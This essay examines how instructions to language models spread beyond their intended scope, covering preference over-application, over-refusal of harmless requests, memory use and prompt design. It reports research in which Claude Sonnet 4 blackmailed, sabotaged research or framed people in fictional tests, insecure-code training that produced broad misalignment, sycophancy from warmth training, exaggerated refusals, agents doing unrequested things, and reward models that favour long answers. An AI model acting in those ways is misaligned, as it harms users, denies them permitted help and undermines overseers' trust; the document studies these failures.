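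Evidence on the second prediction comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which used fictional tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model did so in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then produced new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt and removed those instructions before training. These answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, and training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

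In another dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. It was much smaller and much less like the test, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it worked about as well and led to better results on a broader assessment of behaviour. But when the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the answers, in which Claude rewrote each one to fit the constitution, the rate went back up to 19%.

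These results support giving reasons, although the answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways. They fit less well with the worry about narrow rules. Training on good behaviour without much explanation had little effect even on similar scenarios, and didn't improve behaviour on broader checks. If unexplained behaviour spreads so little, a rule about professional help given without reasons may do less damage to a model's character than Anthropic expects. But the goblins spread without any explanation, which is a reason to doubt this.

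A direct experiment would train several copies of one model on the professional-help rule, varying whether the training gives reasons for the rule and whether the examples include cases where the advice is useless. Researchers could then ask the copies about tax or home repairs and count how often they add needless warnings to protect themselves. None of these studies includes this experiment, so the constitution's example remains plausible but untested.

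### The case for fixed rules

Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. It says rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences or when there is reason to distrust individual judgement. In the post announcing the constitution, Anthropic says it keeps some absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, for especially high-stakes behaviour.

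The professional-help rule may even be a good one on these grounds. As with the nut allergy, one error is much worse than the other. A needless suggestion to see a therapist is a small annoyance, while leaving one out could be disastrous for a person in crisis. A tester can also check the rule by counting the conversations in which the model broke it. But by the constitution's argument, the rule may also damage answers on topics it doesn't cover, which the earlier break-even formula leaves out. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on the size of that damage, which nobody has measured.

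Other critics object to how Anthropic justifies relying on judgement in place of rules. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, dispute its comparison of Claude to an experienced professional. People trust such professionals to use their judgement partly because they can lose their licence or be sued when they get it wrong, and neither applies to a model. The critics also complain that the constitution relies on words like "harm" and "ethical" without defining them, and they suggest human rights law as a source of definitions. When the standard is good judgement, a user can't easily prove that a model misjudged her case.

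BISI's *Claude's New Constitution* points out that no robust method exists for confirming that a model has taken on the values in the constitution and isn't merely performing compliance. This weakens Anthropic's argument in particular, because a claim about self-image needs some way to measure self-image, and a model's answers to questions like those of Del Pinal and colleagues may not match its behaviour. Compliance with rules is also hard to verify in untested situations, but the expected behaviour is at least clear.

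On the other side, *Model Integrity and Character* argues that AI systems will meet situations that no rulebook anticipated, and so need something like character. Rules and character can be combined, as Anthropic does. The disagreement is mostly about when to use each, and it would be easier to resolve if researchers could predict how far the effects of training on each would spread to other situations.

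### Narrow training with broad effects

Some researchers have tried to predict how trained behaviour will spread. Their attempts follow several surprising results, sometimes called weird generalisation, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples changed a model's behaviour on unrelated topics. In the best-known experiment, models trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned in conversations that had nothing to do with code. According to *What am I if not an AI*, later work found that models trained to claim consciousness also developed opinions and preferences that the original models lacked.

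Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured this kind of spread on a larger scale. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of a model on 49 of them, one value per copy. They did this with four base models, using both DPO and supervised fine-tuning. They then tested each copy on thousands of scenarios in which two values supported different actions.

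Let a be how often the original model sided with some value, and a′ how often the trained copy did. The score is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

If a model favoured honesty in 40% of the relevant scenarios before training on some other value and in 70% afterwards, G is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so training closed half of the gap to 100%. If the rate instead fell to 20%, G would be −0.5.

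Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these scores before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared what happened inside the model when it acted on each value and reached 0.45, still far from the ceiling of about 0.89 for predictions of this type.

This matters for any attempt to confine a trained instruction to its scope. C3PO chose its near-scope requests by topic and wording, on the assumption that a new behaviour was most likely to spread there. If the spread of values is a guide, wording may be a poor way to find the requests that need protection. Someone who read the Nerdy prompt could have predicted more jokes in other conversations, but could hardly have predicted that a coding agent would mention ogres and pigeons.

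A developer who trains a model on a good value instead of a narrow rule may still get unwanted side effects. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and substantially less accurate.

Weird generalisation resembles overgeneralisation from a stated instruction because the training examples didn't specify where the behaviour should stop, and the model's behaviour changed outside the cases they covered. But the insecure-code experiment gave the model no instruction whose scope it could misread. The model was trained to write insecure code and also began giving harmful advice, which is a different behaviour. The goblin case is a closer match because it began with an instruction meant for certain users, and the same words then appeared in answers to everyone else.

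### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training provides an older example of spread. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program but contains the words "kill a python". It notes that strengthening a model's safety training can sharply increase such refusals.

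XSTest, a 2024 benchmark by Röttger and colleagues, made the problem widely known as "exaggerated safety". It uses safe requests with double meanings or figurative language. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of 32 models, which found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety score and how often it refused harmless requests.

A correlation this strong suggests that many of those models differed mainly in how readily they refused, and much less in how well they recognised harm. It doesn't prove that the two errors must be linked, and the models tested are now at least a year old. A more recent audit, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), measures over-refusal and harmful compliance together, because a model can do well on one of them by always refusing or never refusing. It also cites research that traces many safety failures to overgeneralisation from words or meanings.

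The number of refusals counted depends on how researchers define a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also counts as refusals answers that seem helpful but withhold the main information, or that dwell on risks the user didn't ask about. The study compares models trained on a bare statement of refusal, on the reason for refusing, and on both, to see which part of a safety answer leads to false refusals. It tests whether reasons help keep a trained rule within its scope more directly than Anthropic's test does, because it measures responses to both harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them.

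Of all the cases of spread through training, false refusals are the most similar to overgeneralising a stated instruction. Developers often put the safety rule into words, and the python question is near-scope in Stephan and colleagues' sense. Refusals also correspond to the earlier rates, since refusing harmful requests is appropriate application and refusing harmless ones is misapplication.

But a model has more reason to be cautious about harmful requests than about a user's taste in emojis. People disguise harmful requests as innocent ones, so the wording is less trustworthy, and helping with a harmful request can do far more damage than refusing a harmless one. If it does 99 times as much damage, a model should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. A sensible policy will therefore refuse some harmless requests. This doesn't justify refusing the python question, where the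 probability of harm is close to zero.

In other cases, people disagree about whether the request is in scope. *Blind Refusal* examines models that refuse to help users get around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Unlike the requests in XSTest, these do involve breaking a rule, so a model can't resolve them by reading the words more carefully. Refusing is an over-application only if the developer meant the model to protect just the rules that deserve obedience.

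## Ways to give an instruction a scope

A developer who wants a model to protect fair rules but not absurd ones can say so in the system prompt. This is the easiest way to fix a missing scope because it only requires rewording the instruction. Alternatively, a product can leave the instruction out of prompts where it doesn't apply, a developer can train the model to judge where it applies, or the model can ask whether it does.

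### Stating the condition or the reason

An instruction can state when it applies, as in "no emojis in emails to my manager" rather than "no emojis". A weak model may still apply it too broadly, as Mistral 7B did in tests by Stephan and colleagues. Newer models can do much better with clear wording, and in BenchPreS two extra sentences removed most of Gemini 3 Pro's misapplications.

Anthropic publishes a detailed example for applications where people may ask about doses of medicine. Developers add a block of text to the system prompt that instructs Claude to take a child's dose from the product's label, not from memory. The block applies only when the person explicitly says that the medicine is for a child and isn't a healthcare professional asking as part of their job. It has several versions for different models, and one also describes what is out of scope. In that version, adults who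 ask about their own medicine get the standard dose, and if nobody mentions a child, Claude answers as it would for an adult. Without those lines, a model that has just read several paragraphs of warnings might infer that the developer wants caution about every dose.

Even careful conditions miss cases they should cover. A parent who asks for a dose without mentioning the child is outside the rule and may get an adult's dose, which is the more dangerous error. Another version of the block ends with an instruction not to give dose information to anyone who mentions emotional distress. Read literally, the condition at the top of the block limits that instruction to medicines for children, although the reason for the instruction applies at least as strongly to adults.

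A writer can also give the reason for an instruction or, in Schauer's terms, the purpose behind the rule. Anthropic recommends replacing "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't know how to pronounce them. The explanation widens the rule's scope by suggesting that the model should also avoid other things the engine can't pronounce, such as arrows. It also narrows the scope by suggesting that ellipses are harmless in a file nobody will listen to.

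Anthropic gives no figures for how well this works. An incomplete reason can also make the scope too narrow. For example, a user might explain that her manager dislikes emojis but forget to add that her company also bans them in emails to clients. A model that relies on the stated reason may then put one in the next email to a client.

When older models neglected a tool, some developers tried emphasis instead, with instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so this wording may make them call tools too often. "If in doubt, use [tool]" has the same effect.

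The earlier break-even formula suggests why. Capital letters imply that failing to use a tool would be very bad, without indicating when the tool is useful. If a missed call seems nine times as bad as a needless one, a model should call the tool whenever it has more than a 10% chance of helping. Anthropic advises developers to drop the emphasis and say when to use the tool, such as when it would improve the model's understanding of the problem.

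The same words can therefore have a different effect on each new model. Anthropic's guide includes a long sample instruction against heavy formatting, with a warning that the instruction can remove useful structure from the answers of Claude Fable 5.1, which already formats less than earlier models. Developers who rely on careful wording have to retest it whenever they change models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for things that must hold every time, such as safety rules and required output fields. For matters of judgement, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends decision rules. This lets a developer show the model which instructions are strict and which are rules of thumb. One of the guide's sample prompts tells the model to avoid emojis unless the user asks for them or has clearly established that they suit the conversation.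 If a user pastes in a note full of hearts and asks for a reply in the same style, this rule allows emojis, but a bare "no emojis" would not.

### The comment rule in Claude Code

The case for a blanket rule can weaken as models improve. The system prompt for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to tell the model to write no comments (notes that explain the code to human readers) by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that this was wrong for some requests, because users may have their own preferences and very complex code may need a longer explanation. Anthropic had accepted those errors because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule.

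That was a reasonable tradeoff at the time, because a ban on comments helps whenever the comment would have been wrong. As models began to write better comments, the ban helped less often and did harm more often.

Claude's new instruction is to write code that reads like the surrounding code and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom." It lists no exceptions. The existing files show what the project's programmers want, so the same instruction can produce many comments in one project and none in another. It is less useful in an empty project or one with bad comments.

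This change was part of a much larger cut. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations." The company had read transcripts of its own staff using the tool and found single requests that contained conflicting messages, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". These messages came from the system prompt, other instruction files and users. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but this took more thinking.

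The result is good evidence that these models no longer needed most of the text to write working code, but weaker evidence about scope. Anthropic doesn't describe the evaluations, but coding tests generally check whether a program works, and a missing or unwanted comment rarely affects that. A more direct test would count how many comments programmers delete or add after using each version of the prompt. Anthropic also kept some of the removed text in files that the agent opens only when it needs them.

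### Loading an instruction only where it belongs

Loading an instruction only when it applies has an advantage over wording it better. Models can pick up themes from a prompt even when there is reason to ignore them, but an instruction that isn't in the prompt can't affect the answer.

Anthropic calls its version of this "progressive disclosure". Claude Code's system prompt used to include detailed directions for reviewing and verifying code, although many requests didn't need them. Anthropic moved each set into a "skill", a guide that the agent can open when a task calls for it. The agent also has to search for the full definitions of some tools before it can use them. For a project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, Anthropic recommends a short file that covers the project's purpose and pitfalls, with a tree of other files to load when needed, rather than one file that collects every known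 practice.

An instruction can be loaded within a fixed boundary, such as a project or folder, or whenever the model chooses to load it. A fixed boundary is predictable, and the user can check it. If she keeps "no emojis" in a work project, the instruction won't be loaded when she writes a party invitation elsewhere. In the study of ChatGPT's memory in software tasks, participants also preferred memory limited to a project over memory about the person. But many preferences don't follow such boundaries. A project boundary doesn't help someone who writes to both her manager and her friends in the same project, and an instruction she wants everywhere has to be in every project, or the model will under-apply it.

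When the model chooses which instruction files to open, an instruction's scope can depend on the task, but the model has to judge that scope before it has read the whole instruction. If it doesn't open a file it needs, it doesn't apply any of the instructions in it, and the user may not find out why.

A rough calculation suggests that selective loading could still be useful. With the default prompt in BenchPreS, Claude 4.5 Sonnet applied 88% of suitable preferences and 53% of unsuitable ones. If the system loaded 95% of the suitable preferences and only 10% of the unsuitable ones (invented figures), and the model applied the loaded preferences at the same rates as before, the appropriate application rate would be 0.95 × 0.88, or about 84%, and the misapplication rate would be 0.10 × 0.53, or about 5%. With 30% of requests in scope, and a correct application gaining as much as a misapplication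 loses, the value per request would rise from −0.11 to about +0.21. This is probably too optimistic, because the model is also likely to apply the unsuitable preferences that look suitable enough to be loaded.

How a product stores an instruction matters too. For agents that keep notes between sessions, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends one lesson per file, with a one-line summary at the top and a record of why the lesson mattered. The note "no emojis; she wanted an email to her manager to look serious" keeps most of the context that "prefers no emojis" loses. The guide also recommends deleting notes that turn out to be wrong.

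Automatic saving can make it harder for users to control an instruction's scope. Claude Code users used to add memory entries themselves with a keyboard shortcut, so they could word each one. The agent now automatically saves what it classes as relevant. This saves users effort, but the model's wording then sets the scope of a remark that the user may have meant for one file.

### Learning from users which memories help

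Training could directly improve the model's judgement of when an instruction applies. C3PO trained models on one instruction at a time, using requests that GPT-4 had sorted into in-scope and near-scope. Training a model to judge new cases would require evidence of what users themselves want, but the benchmarks for stored preferences mostly rely on other people's labels or on models.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), by researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities, provides some of that evidence. Participants judged answers to their own past requests, written with and without their memories. They first ran a prompt in their ChatGPT accounts that produced a profile of them and a list of recent requests, then added events from the past month. For each request, a search picked the nine most similar entries from this material, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus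 5 wrote one answer with those entries and one without.

Three prompts varied how readily the model should use the memories. The conservative prompt allowed a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary one called for memories where relevant and appropriate, and the aggressive one encouraged using them whenever possible. Removing unreliable responses left 821 judgements from 87 people.

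| Prompt and model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, all models | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, all models | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive, all models | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

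Memory gave no clear advantage overall, and people liked it less the more strongly the prompt told the model to use it. With the same ordinary prompt, people tended to prefer Claude's and GPT's answers with memory, but preferred Gemini's without it by nearly two to one. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model in the same family, also had the highest misapplication rate in BenchPreS.

These percentages don't measure how often memory helps in everyday use. For each participant, a model selected the 15 requests where memory changed the answer most, so the many requests where it changed little are missing. Participants also knew that the answers differed in their use of memory, which may have made them look for it.

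The researchers then tested whether automatic judges could predict people's choices. They used the 291 pairs where someone had called one answer "much better", because weaker preferences were unstable. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same answer 74% of the time if their first preference had been strong and 59% if it had been slight.

The judges did poorly and were biased towards the answer with memory. People chose that answer in 45% of these pairs. GPT-5.2, which saw the request, the memories and both answers, chose it in 67%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model (one trained to score answers), chose it in 81%. When the researchers hid the memories from Skywork, the figure fell to 20%.

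This may be the study's most important result for training, because a developer who used such a judge to reward an assistant would teach it to use memories more often than people want. Such training incentives may cause over-application, although nobody has shown that any company's assistant learned its habits this way. The result is also a reason for caution about benchmarks in which models judge whether an answer suits a user.

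To build a better judge, the researchers showed a language model small batches of pairs along with people's choices, and had it propose criteria that could explain them. In one run, merging the duplicates left twelve criteria. Three concerned memory: how relevant the memories were to the request, whether the evidence justified the answer's assumptions about the user, and whether the answer assumed more than the request established. The other nine included length, headings and whether the answer gave a clear next step. Each criterion became a number x comparing the two answers or describing the pair, and a standard statistical model learned a weight w for each:

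P(person prefers the answer with memory) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

As in the DPO formula, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant b reflects any general leaning towards or against memory. The researchers always tested the predictor on people whose choices it hadn't seen.

| Predictor | All pairs | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common choice in each column | 55.0% | 51.8% | 70.6% | 75.6% |
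| Skywork, given the memories | 52.9% | 63.6% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 58.1% | 53.6% | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with written criteria | 59.6% | 52.3% | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Learned weights, memory criteria only | 62.5% | 55.5% | 65.4% | 71.1% |
| Learned weights, other criteria only | 67.0% | 60.0% | 71.3% | 77.8% |
| Learned weights, all criteria | 72.8% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 82.2% |

Giving GPT-5.2 written criteria hardly helped, so the gain came mostly from learning how much weight people give to each criterion. The predictor was also more accurate when it was confident. It was correct about 89% of the time on the quarter of pairs where its estimate was furthest from 50%.

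The 55% baseline makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. That baseline always chooses the answer without memory, but people's usual choice depended on which model had written the pair. Always picking the more common choice for each model would have been right in 187 of the 291 pairs, or 64%. The full predictor is about nine points more accurate than that, mostly because of the GPT-5.2 pairs. On the 181 Gemini and Claude pairs, it got only nine more right than the per-model rule.

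The researchers compare their 72.8% with the 73.9% of strong preferences that people repeated, but the highest achievable accuracy could be above 73.9%. Suppose a person picks the answer she usually prefers with probability q each time. She then agrees with herself with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 73.9% when q is about 0.85. A perfect predictor of her usual choice would therefore be right about 85% of the time. Both the 73.9% and the 85% are imprecise because they rest on only 46 comparisons.

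In the predictor, each increase of one standard deviation in the relevance of the memories multiplied the odds that people preferred the answer with memory by about 1.5. The factor was about 1.4 for well-justified assumptions and about 0.8 for unwarranted ones. All three make sense as guides to scope, but the largest factors were 1.9 for having more headings than the other answer and 1.8 for being longer. An assistant trained to maximise the predictor's score could therefore raise it by writing long answers with many headings, without getting better at using memory.

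One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to separate the two. A user with a presentation due the next afternoon asked when to work on it. With memory, the model suggested noon, because her profile described that as her most productive time. Without memory, it gave a longer plan with headings, a final run-through and a backup check. She judged the longer plan much better but didn't explain why. The memory was relevant and the model used it sensibly, so she may have just liked the fuller plan.

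The study's judge has only predicted preferences so far, and nobody has used it to train an assistant. Its weights are the same for everyone, so it can learn that people in general dislike unwarranted assumptions, but it can't distinguish between two colleagues who both typed "keep it short" and meant different things. RP-Reasoner is also designed to judge when a preference matters, and it needs no training.

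### When a question is worth the interruption

If the instruction's wording, the memory and general knowledge don't settle the scope, the model can ask the user. OpenAI's sample prompt tells the model to ask only if the answer depends heavily on the missing information or guessing could be risky, and to ask a narrow question. Anthropic suggests that Claude Fable 5 should pause only for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes in the scope of the work, or information that only the user has. Neither company publishes measurements of how well these rules work.

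We can work out what a good rule should look like from the earlier quantities. Without asking, the model can ignore the instruction, which is worth 0, or apply it, which is worth p·g − (1 − p)·l on average, where p is again the probability that the request is in scope, g the gain and l the loss. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it applies the instruction only when it should, which is worth p·g. The benefit of asking is the difference between p·g and the better of the two guesses:

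benefit of asking = min( p·g, (1 − p)·l )

Asking is worthwhile if the interruption bothers the user less than the expected loss from guessing. In the emoji example, the probability that the instruction covers a message to a friend was about 0.27. With g = l = 1, the expected loss is also 0.27, so asking is worthwhile only if the interruption bothers her less than about a quarter as much as a wrong guess would. A question about emojis before a short message would probably bother most people more than that.

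Asking the user a question is most valuable when the model is unsure what she wants and either mistake would be serious. High stakes alone don't justify it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a user wants a joke in her letter to a bank, where a good joke would have a value of 1 and an unwanted one a value of -20. Asking is worth only 0.02, because the model can leave the joke out and will nearly always be right. Now suppose a user once said "don't mention my diagnosis" and wants a medical summary for a new doctor. If there is a 20% chance that she wants the diagnosis left out here too, and either mistake would have a value of -10, asking is worth 2. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's condition still seems slightly too broad, since missing information can change the answer a great deal and still be easy to guess.

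Asking about scope can also help with later messages. When the user types "no emojis", the model could ask whether she means work emails or everything. If she then writes fifty messages to friends, the benefit of 0.27 per message adds up to 13.5. She may still forget exceptions that she would recognise when they came up, and she would soon tire of an assistant that asked this after every correction. The product also has to store her answer and its scope.

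When a model should ask depends on whether anyone is there to answer. If an agent is working alone, a question can stop the work for hours. In these cases, Anthropic recommends telling the model to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request and to offer follow-ups when it has finished. An assistant drafting a party invitation could leave the emojis in and say so. This interrupts the user less than asking beforehand, and works as long as they read the draft before it goes out.

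The model can also ask what the user wants by offering choices. Claude Opus 4.8 has a persistent default style in web design, with cream backgrounds and serif type, and a general instruction such as "don't use cream" tends to move it to another fixed palette. Anthropic recommends having the model propose four different designs and letting the user pick one before it builds anything. People often find it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it. Anthropic also notes that vague instructions spread over many turns tend to make the model less efficient and sometimes less accurate, which is a reason to ask early.

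Memory can sometimes make a clarifying question unnecessary. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives another example, in which a user asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memory, the assistant had to ask what "them" meant, but with access to a note about a film trilogy, it recommended one film per evening. The user slightly preferred the answer that used memory.

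### Literal reading or judgement

Even good remedies leave open how a model should treat an instruction whose scope nobody has settled. Anthropic describes both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 as literal. According to its guide *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, Sonnet 5, like Opus 4.8, doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another, and it doesn't infer requests that the user didn't make. Anthropic's advice for Fable 5 and Opus 5 relies more on the model's judgement. The two approaches can coexist, and Anthropic doesn't say that the newer models have stopped reading literally.

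The case for literal reading is strongest when people can test an instruction before relying on it. A developer who runs thousands of documents through a model needs the instruction to have the same effect every time. If the model ignores a heading that the developer forgot to mention, the error will appear in every document, and adding one sentence to the instruction will fix it. If the model guesses instead, it may guess differently from one document to the next, which makes the errors harder to find. Literal reading also lets the person who wrote the instruction decide what it covers, including by leaving something out on purpose.

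A model that first reads an instruction such as "don't use emoji" narrowly, and widens its reading after complaints, would get more useful feedback than one that starts with a wide reading, because users notice an unwanted emoji more readily than a missing one.

The first argument for relying on a model's judgement is that nobody can list every situation an instruction has to cover, such as every piece of code that deserves a comment. The old Claude Code prompt shows what happens when a developer uses a short rule instead. Anthropic reports that one brief instruction about brevity works as well on Fable 5 as naming each wordy habit, and that detailed skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for this one and can make its work worse. Ordinary users also have no test suite and little patience for drafting conditions. They speak to an assistant as they would to a colleague,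 and leave out what a colleague would understand.

Supporters of relying on the model's judgement acknowledge its drawbacks. Anthropic warns that Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody asked for, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code, and advises developers to state what the model should not do. Users therefore still have to spell some things out, but they list limits instead of extensions. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), a staff member writes that Claude acts on its best guess of what he wants where his instructions leave gaps, and that longer work has more gaps. If each guess were right 95% of the time and the guesses were independent, a task with twenty guesses would have all of them right only 36% of the time.

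Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "literal". One is to apply an instruction only to the item it came with, which is what Anthropic describes in Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The other is to apply the words to everything they cover. If a user says "no emojis" about a single email, the first reading limits the instruction to that email and the second applies it everywhere. A standing instruction in a system prompt applies broadly under both readings, because the system prompt comes with every request. Read literally, Claude Code's old rule would have kept comments out of code that needed them. The first kind of literal reading therefore protects against over-applying a passing remark, but either kind can over-apply a standing instruction.

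Overgeneralisation doesn't always produce visible errors. When a code review prompt tells Opus 4.8 not to nitpick, the developer never sees the bugs the model leaves out. Anthropic recommends asking the model to report everything with an estimate of severity, then filtering the list in a separate step. If the model has to filter the list itself, the developer should replace words like "important" with a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result.

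Developers can also use software to enforce some of the instructions that most need to be read literally. When another program has to read the output, they can use what Anthropic calls structured outputs, which constrain a response to a fixed format. They then don't have to depend on how the model interprets a formatting instruction, and they can apply the constraint only to the requests that need it. A fixed format can't determine whether a user would want emojis in a message to a colleague who is also a friend, so the model still has to use judgement or ask.
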